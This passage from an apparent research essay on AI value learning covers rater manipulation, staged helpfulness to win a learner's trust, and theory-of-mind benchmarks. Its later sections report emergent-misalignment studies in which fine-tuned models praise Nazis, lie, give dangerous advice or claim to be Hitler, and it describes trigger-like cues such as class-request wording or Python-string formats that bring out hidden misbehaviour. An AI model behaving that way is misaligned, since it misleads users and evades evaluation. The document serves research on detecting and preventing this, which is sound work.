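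Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates a separate reward function for each rater, takes the median weight across raters for each feature, and then chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable reward consistent with the data. Using the median limits how much a liar can shift the result. If five raters give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims 50 instead, the mean jumps to 12 and the median stays at 3. The most that a rater can gain by lying roughly halves when each rater supplies four times as many labels. These guarantees depend on strong assumptions, including that the system can adjust each feature of its behavior independently.

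Taking the median rating doesn't help if most raters are hostile. Strategyproofness doesn't remove malice either, since it only encourages people to report their preferences truthfully. If Alice prefers Y because it hurts Bob and truthfully reports that preference, a strategyproof method will count it like any other.

Removing malice can also conflict with encouraging honesty. Once Alice learns that the learner ignores her wish to hurt Bob, she has a reason to disguise it by claiming that Y is worth more to her. The learner could detect this by offering her choices that affect only how much Bob gets, but only if she doesn't see the purpose of the test. Hardly any work seems to address malice and strategic reporting together.

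### Staged help

If a learner trusts sources more after seeing them help others, those sources have a new reason to help when the learner is watching. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products, or a political group that wants to influence what it says, might gain a great deal by winning its trust this way. The infant experiments didn't have this problem, because the puppets gained nothing if the infant reached for them.

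Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, show how an agent could stage help, although their aim was to produce better animations. They start with the inverse planning model that Ullman and colleagues tested on films of a maze, and use it to predict what an audience will infer. The characters are now a strong robot and a weak cube of cheese in a kitchen with two colored tiles. A program then searches for the sequence of events that makes the audience most confident the robot is helping, by maximizing

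$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\rho > 0 \mid \text{everything shown up to time } t)$$

This expression rewards the robot only for appearing to care about the cheese at every moment of the film, whether or not it actually cares.

The researchers showed the animations to 98 people. For animations the program made to depict help, 73% of viewers on average said the robot was helping. For ordinary animations, where the robot had a positive care weight and acted on it efficiently, only 6% did. For hindering, the figures were 62% and 29%. The ordinary helper looked indifferent partly because it often had nothing to do, for example when the cheese had already reached its tile.

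This is a problem for the proposal to reward visible helpfulness. A source who wants to be helpful will often do things that nobody notices, or sensibly do nothing. A learner that ranks sources by how confident it is in their goodwill could therefore end up preferring those who want to look helpful and so seek out occasions where their help is obvious.

The same program can produce a plot twist by making the robot seem as likely as possible to be helping in the first half of the film and hindering in the second. In the resulting animation, the robot pushes the cheese to its tile, then keeps pushing and traps it against a wall. A source could likewise behave well until the learner trusts it, then behave badly. Chandra and colleagues allow for such changes by having their simulated audience assume a very small chance at each step that the characters' goals have changed, so it gradually gives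 old evidence less weight.

The program has an advantage over most real sources because it also controls the cheese and the starting positions. But someone with two accounts can stage a kind act by posting a question under one name and generously answering it under the other. A learner should therefore give little weight to help given to recipients it knows nothing about.

In the earlier example of a climber and a bystander, a reputation motive would make an upward push much weaker evidence of good intent. A helper pushed the climber up with probability 0.53 and a hinderer with probability 0.11, so one upward push favored the helper by about 5 to 1. Suppose that anyone who pushes the climber up in front of the learner also gains trust worth 1.5 to them. The probabilities rise to 0.96 for the helper and 0.71 for the hinderer, so the same push favors the helper by only 1.4 to 1. An observer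 who overlooked this motive would still treat each push as 5 to 1 evidence, and would grow more confident with every push that the bystander was a helper.

### Costly help and unseen help

Help that takes more effort is harder to fake, but only if the effort outweighs what the faker stands to gain. In the same example, ignoring noise, the hinderer will push the climber up whenever the effort is below 0.9, and the helper will do so whenever it is below 1.9. Pushing the climber up therefore distinguishes the helper from the hinderer only when the effort is between 0.9 and 1.9.

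These thresholds rise with the value of trust. If the learner's trust were worth 10 instead of 1.5, only help that required a sacrifice of between 9.4 and 10.4 would distinguish the two. The more influential an AI system becomes, the more a source would have to sacrifice to prove its good intentions, and many sincere people could not make that sacrifice. A rich organization could, and a large donation might be a smaller sacrifice for it than an afternoon is for a single parent.

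An agent can also appear to exert more effort than it does. In another experiment by Chandra and colleagues, an animated lamp-like character pulled a box up a hill, and the program optimized its movements to make a light box look heavy. Nearly 96% of viewers judged this box heavier than another box of the same weight, and about 69% judged it heavier than a box five times its weight. A learner that estimates goodwill from visible effort could be fooled in the same way.

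Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, come closest to a learner that uses help requiring a sacrifice from the helper. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game. Each player made onion soup on one side of a kitchen, while a partner on the other side had to walk much further for onions. Players thought the partner was a person, but a computer controlled it. They could leave onions on a bridge for the partner, but this left them less time to make their own soup. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered and White players shared 0.14.

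Inverse reinforcement learning recovered the difference. The system trained on Latino players put more value on the partner having an onion and shared more readily in six new kitchen layouts. When the researchers translated "onions" into "resources" by hand, it also gave away more money in a quite different game.

The method learns how generous a group is on average and then behaves the same way. It does not infer whether any player means well or give more weight to players who share, so a system trained on people who never share would learn not to share. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only the players' behavior, not their intentions, and that the stakes were low. Sharing also seems to have depended on more than character. Players who received help in the second round shared considerably more in the third, while those who received none shared about as much as before. An observer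 who saw only the third round might therefore mistake gratitude for a generous disposition.

Unseen help is better evidence of good intent than help that requires sacrifice, because a source who expects no audience has no reason to help just to seem kind. In the climber example, an upward push that the bystander believes nobody will ever know about still favors the bystander being a helper by 5 to 1, even if being trusted would be very valuable to them. Quiet corrections to other people's work and anonymous answers to beginners' questions would be evidence of this kind. So would records made before anyone knew a learner might use them, although people have always had reasons to look good to one another.

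To collect this evidence, the learner has to watch sources when they think no one is watching, which most of them would resent and the law may forbid. The method also stops working once people find out about it. If sources learn that a system studies their private messages, they will write them with the system in mind, and honest people may become more guarded as well.

A designer can instead reduce what a source gains by being trusted. The hinderer in the example does better by pushing the climber up than down only if trust is worth more than 0.8. The learner can make a good reputation less worth faking by limiting how much any one source can influence it, as the median does, and by checking important conclusions against sources that are independent of each other. The limit also reduces the influence of the people with the best intentions, so the learner gives up some of the benefit of finding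 them. The limit would have to apply to groups as well as individuals, because otherwise a group with a thousand accounts could collect a thousand small shares of trust.

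## Whether current AI systems already make this inference

Engineers may not need to build this inference from scratch. Large language models train on a lot of writing about people who help, cheat and protect one another, and may have partly learned to make the inference from it. Researchers can test this by asking a model who is helping in a scene, or by checking whether training makes a model learn more from people who mean well than from people who don't. A value learner needs to learn more from well-meaning people, and a model can identify who is helping without being able to do this.

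### Tests that ask who is helping

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, created 500 animations of two simple shapes moving objects around a space with walls. A simulator gave each shape either a goal of its own or the goal of helping or hindering the other, so the researchers knew the right answer. Two neural networks trained on some of the animations labeled 100 new ones as friendly, neutral or adversarial, and were right 77% and 61% of the time. An inverse planning program was right 88% of the time, and the most common human answer was right 99% of the time.

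Individual viewers do less well than the group. In Ying and colleagues' 2026 study of physical simulation, which used these animations again, the average person got 89% of the relationships right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, did worse than people and had particular trouble when the two shapes were trying to take the same object to different places. The relationship labels are also broader than helping and hindering. "Adversarial" covers both competitors and saboteurs, so a system can label every relationship correctly without distinguishing competitors from saboteurs.

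Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned classic infant experiments into tests for machines. In one, an agent goes to the same object eight times, and then the two objects swap places. A model passes if it rates a move to the other object as more surprising than a move to the usual object in its new position. The neural networks they tested did not reason like infants. In a 2023 follow-up, *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, the team showed the benchmark's videos to 11-month-olds, who expected agents to pursue objects rather than places and to take efficient routes. The networks again failed to match the infants. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presents a Bayesian model that does better. None of the benchmark's five tasks involves one agent helping another, so it tests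 only the abilities an observer needs before it can recognize help.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of general-purpose models. It uses simulated household scenes, each presented partly on video and partly in text. In one, Kevin is looking for a magazine, Jessica sends him to the bedroom cabinet, and he finds no magazine there. The model must judge whether Jessica is helping, hindering or indifferent, assuming that she knows what is in the cabinet. The best answer is that she is hindering, since she would know the magazine isn't there. The benchmark has 300 questions like this one about social goals, each with three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

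Two years later, *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported results for newer models and methods on the same benchmark.

| Who answered | Correct on social goals |
|---|---|
| People | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 test | 39.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 test | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o with inverse planning (LIMP), 2024 test | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o, 2026 test | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 test | 84.7% |
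| GPT-5.4 with a record of what each character saw and heard (PIP-ToM) | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o with a formal record of states and actions (PDDL-Mind) | 92.0% |

In 2024, general-purpose models were barely better than guessing. Shi and colleagues found that the models often failed to distinguish deliberate hindering from help that failed because the helper had a false belief. Giving GPT-4o a correct list of the characters' actions raised its score across all question types only from 50.6% to 53.2%, so misreading the video was not the main problem.

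Shi and colleagues' own method, LIMP, did better by using GPT-4o for inverse planning, where it only has to estimate how likely each action and remark would be if the character were trying to help or to hinder. They explain that a language model is much better at writing a lie for a character who wants to mislead somebody than at recognizing such a lie.

By 2026 much of the gap had closed. GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, answered about 85% of the questions correctly without any special method. The best hybrid system scored 92%, which may not be below human level, because the human score comes from only 18 people and roughly 90 answers about social goals. One reason for caution is that GPT-4o scored 39.6% in one paper and 57.0% in the other, which suggests that how researchers present the scenes can matter almost as much as which model they use.

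### Knowing what somebody saw, and using it

The *MuMA-ToM* questions state what the character knows or wants, because the scene alone often fits several explanations. This makes the scoring fair but leaves out one of the hardest parts of the inference, since a value learner reading an online argument has to infer what each person knew.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this unprompted. They showed nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, pictures of colored blocks on a table. A screen hid one block from a person on the far side. If that person asks for the largest block and it is the hidden one, they must mean the largest block they can see.

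When asked directly, the models identified the blocks the person could see 71% of the time. But when they had to choose which block to move, they were right only 12% of the time and moved the hidden block 78% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 scenes right, while seven of the other eight models got none. The models' average accuracy rose to 59% when the prompt first made them work out what the person could see. These figures are for answers without step-by-step reasoning, which corrected the failure in several models. Adults also make this mistake, although less often. In published studies, the gap between knowing what another person can see and acting on it is about 44 percentage points for adults, compared with 59 for the models.

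So a model might be able to report that a rater never saw the correct answer and still judge the rater as though they had. An engineer could reduce this risk by always having the model list what each person knew before judging them. The hybrid systems in the table do something similar, which may be why they help weaker models most.

Zhang and colleagues also showed the models short films in which one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives another. Other language models scored the models' descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles. The nine models averaged 2.3, while typical adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3. The test used only four such films, and the models saw each one as a single image of 16 frames, so they may have missed some of the motion. Still, today's models probably infer intentions better from a written account than from movement alone,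 which is what the infant experiments use.

### Insecure code and the security class

A model could pass all these tests even if its training took no account of anyone's intentions. The best evidence about training comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained well-behaved models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets an answer containing a security flaw that nobody mentions. The resulting models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original rates of such answers were 20% on eight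 selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Two control experiments make this relevant to intentions.

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misbehavior in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Code with an unmentioned flaw | Yes |
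| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same flawed code | No |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Sound code | No |

The first two sets contain identical answers and differ only in the user's request, which determines whether the flaw is sabotage or what the user wanted. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original explanation, which is that when a user asks for insecure code, the assistant's answer makes sense without any bad intentions, so training on it should not make a model malicious.

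An ideal observer would make this inference. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and put a flaw in 90% of their answers, while other programmers do so in 5% of theirs. After three flawed answers that nobody requested, the probability that the programmer is malicious rises from 1% to 98%. If the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the probability stays at 1%.

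But the observer should also consider incompetence. If another 9% of programmers are well-meaning but careless, and also put flaws in 90% of their code, the probability of malice levels off at 10%, no matter how many flawed answers the observer sees. This is again the problem of telling bad aims from bad planning. Training on flawed code should therefore make a model more careless than malicious, unless something else about the examples suggests the flaws are deliberate.

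A value learner should trust a source less after inferring that it is malicious. The models in these experiments do not, even if they infer malice. The source here is whoever wrote the assistant's answers, and training rewards the model for writing like that person. The model may therefore take on more of a bad character when the answers reveal that character more clearly.

### Explanations for the difference

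Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why the effects of narrow training spread to other behavior. On the inference account, bad examples are evidence about what kind of author the model should imitate, and the model uses the same representation of the author on every subject. On the accumulation account, the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behavior too.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, process the same text twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an introduction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity was similar across four unrelated subjects, so the model seems to have had a general representation of a reckless speaker before any harmful training. When Nadaf removed this pattern of activity throughout the harmful training,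 the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless-speaker pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These results support the inference account, although removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The account also fits Nadaf's finding that a fixed amount of bad data caused more general misbehavior when it covered four subjects than when it covered only one. An observer judging character should respond this way, for the same reason that helping several people is better evidence of kindness than helping one person many times.

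However, results from the same model gave little support to the idea that stated intentions matter. Nadaf compared training on insecure code with and without a stated educational purpose. The first training step on the unexplained code pushed the model slightly further toward misaligned answers than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two data sets had in common. A first step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed it further than either. After 375 steps, models trained on the unexplained code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version, so the well-known difference between the two had disappeared or even reversed. This was one fairly small model, and the effect may need a larger one.

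*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation, overtraining. In its experiments, models mastered the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early can avoid the problem. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. These results explain when misalignment appears, but not why the class request prevented it, since the versions with and without the request had the same answers and could have been overtrained equally.

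### When an evil prompt works as well as a good reason

The class request makes the assistant's intentions innocent, but it also makes insecure code the expected answer. Either change could explain the result. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) separated the two changes in *Inoculation Prompting*, although their main aim was to prevent misalignment. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example, then tested the model without it.

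This instruction almost eliminated the broad misbehavior, even though it states bad intentions. If training responded to good intentions, the instruction should have made the misbehavior worse. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes the model likely to write bad code, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behavior everywhere else. The class request could work the same way, by making the answer unsurprising.

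The instruction's meaning still mattered to some extent. An instruction saying that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error also worked, while a similar-looking one that did not mention errors had no effect. But small changes in wording had large effects. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better than ones that only mentioned being evil.

Another of their experiments is hard to explain by intentions. They trained a model on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers were harmless, yet the model became somewhat misaligned on other subjects. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues propose that the model infers malice even from these answers. A simpler possibility is that training on odd answers of any kind moves a model away from its usual helpful character. If so, a learner of this sort would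 treat eccentric sources much like hostile ones.

### The class request as a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original study, tested the educational models again in 2026. With ordinary questions, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data were almost never misaligned, as before. The researchers then put the same questions inside a request resembling the training data, which stated that the user was preparing class materials and that the answer would contain no intentional errors. With this wording, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. For instance, when asked about gender roles, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions.

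The classroom setting brought out the bad behavior, though it should have been one of the safest if training had taught these models that the assistant meant well. The intent reading could still hold if the models had learned to provide bad examples for teachers, as the users in the training data wanted, but the statement that the answer contained no intentional errors makes this less convincing. The result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o was misaligned only 0.3% of the time with the same request.

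Other experiments suggest more clearly that models respond to an instruction's wording. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without the instruction, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. But some often did when given the opposite instruction in similar words, never to adopt an unexpected character. In another experiment, an instruction to give right answers triggered misbehavior that the researchers had tied to an instruction to give wrong ones. This did not happen when GPT-4.1 was trained on answers it had written itself, so the problem can be reduced. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found something similar with an invented word meant to confine bad behavior to one context. Negating the instruction often failed to stop the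 behavior, although the effect varied widely in strength between training runs.

Dubiński and colleagues found a related result when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model seemed well behaved, with misaligned answers below 0.4%. But when the instructions asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles code, the rate was 22.3%. The model had learned to act like each source in the settings where that source usually appeared, rather than discounting the bad source or averaging it with the good one. For a value learner, this means a hostile minority could have little effect on standard tests and still control the system's behavior on the subjects the minority writes about.

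Nadaf's experiments suggest that models represent what kind of character is speaking and that training can change it. But whether the character appears seems to depend heavily on associated words and formats, as the cue-based account predicts. None of these experiments shows a model learning more from people because they mean well.

### Learning which sources are accurate

The closest thing to learned trust comes from an experiment on accuracy by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings of letters, then trained language models on statements that defined these aliases, such as a statement that a certain string stands for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags.

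The first stage of training also included questions and answers about the people behind the aliases. These answers agreed with the definitions under the first tag and contradicted those under the second, so a model could learn which tag was reliable. The second stage contained definitions of new aliases under both tags, with no answers to check them against. When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the models relied more on the definitions under the reliable tag. The first stage had changed how much the models learned from later text, though nobody had programmed a rule for weighting sources. The effect was stronger in larger models.

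Tan and colleagues later found that a label can also reduce what a model learns. They first taught a small model to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, always with that instruction. When tested without the instruction, the model had picked up the capital letters but much less of the Spanish, because the name Bob already accounted for the language. The method worked less well with a second name, Alice, which stood for capital letters. In both studies, a label that had no meaning at first changed what the model learned from later training.

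A tag in the first study could represent a website or a rater, so a language model may already learn to rely on some of its sources more than others. But the models tracked whether sources were accurate, not whether they had good intentions, so a cruel person who was always right would get the good tag.

The models also needed a set of correct answers in the first stage, which a value learner would usually lack. An engineer could try replacing the answers with records of how each source treats other people, then see whether the model learns more from the sources that help. No study described here has tested this.

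### Changing only what somebody knew

To test whether a model infers intent or picks up on associated words, researchers should keep the act identical and change only what the actor knew, as in the experiment with the elephants and the doors. The insecure-code control does not do this, because the class request also changes the user's wording and purpose.

A model that answers questions could be given two versions of the magazine story. In both, somebody moves the magazine from the cabinet to a table, and Jessica later tells Kevin to look in the cabinet. In one version, Jessica is in the bedroom watching the move while Paul is in the garden. In the other, Paul is in the bedroom watching while Jessica is in the garden. The two versions use the same words, with only the names swapped, so a system that relies on vocabulary would give the same answer to both.

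The researchers should also vary the outcome. In half the stories, someone puts the magazine back without Jessica knowing, so Kevin finds it where she told him to look.

| | Kevin finds nothing | Kevin finds the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica saw the magazine leave the cabinet | She tried to mislead him and succeeded | She tried to mislead him and failed |
| Jessica did not see it leave | She tried to help and failed | She tried to help and succeeded |

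A system's answers would differ between the rows if it judged by intent and between the columns if it judged by outcome. It should get credit only if it judges all four stories correctly, because a system that always answered "hindering" would be correct on half of the individual stories but never on all four.

Liao and colleagues ran a similar test for beliefs. They took 50 stories and varied where an object went and whether a character saw it move. Without a separate record of what each character had seen, their system always identified the object's real location, but when the character had missed the move, it was right about the character's belief only 22% of the time. Adding the record raised that figure to 99%, and the share of stories for which the system got all four versions right rose from 12% to 96%. None of the questions involved helping or hindering, so a version of this test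 for intent is still needed.

A training version of the experiment could again use flawed code. In one data set, the assistant is warned about a security flaw before it writes code containing that flaw, and in the other, it writes the same code and receives the same warning afterwards. If the effect of training depends on intent, the first data set should cause more general misbehavior. The researchers would need to choose examples where the original model assigns the flawed code about the same probability in both versions. Otherwise, the difference might come only from how unexpected the code was to the model.

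Testing trust requires one more experiment, which could use the two-stage design of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. In the first stage, Ann and Ben answer easy questions and are wrong equally often. Ann always opens a file containing the correct answers before she responds, while Ben opens it only afterwards. Ann therefore seems to be misleading people, while Ben is just guessing badly. In the second stage, both open the file before answering new questions, and the model is not shown the correct answers.

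A model that tracks each person's accuracy would learn equally little from both, since their records are equally bad. A model that had learned to associate opening the file with being wrong would distrust Ben now as well. Only a model that had inferred why each of them was wrong would believe Ben and still doubt Ann.
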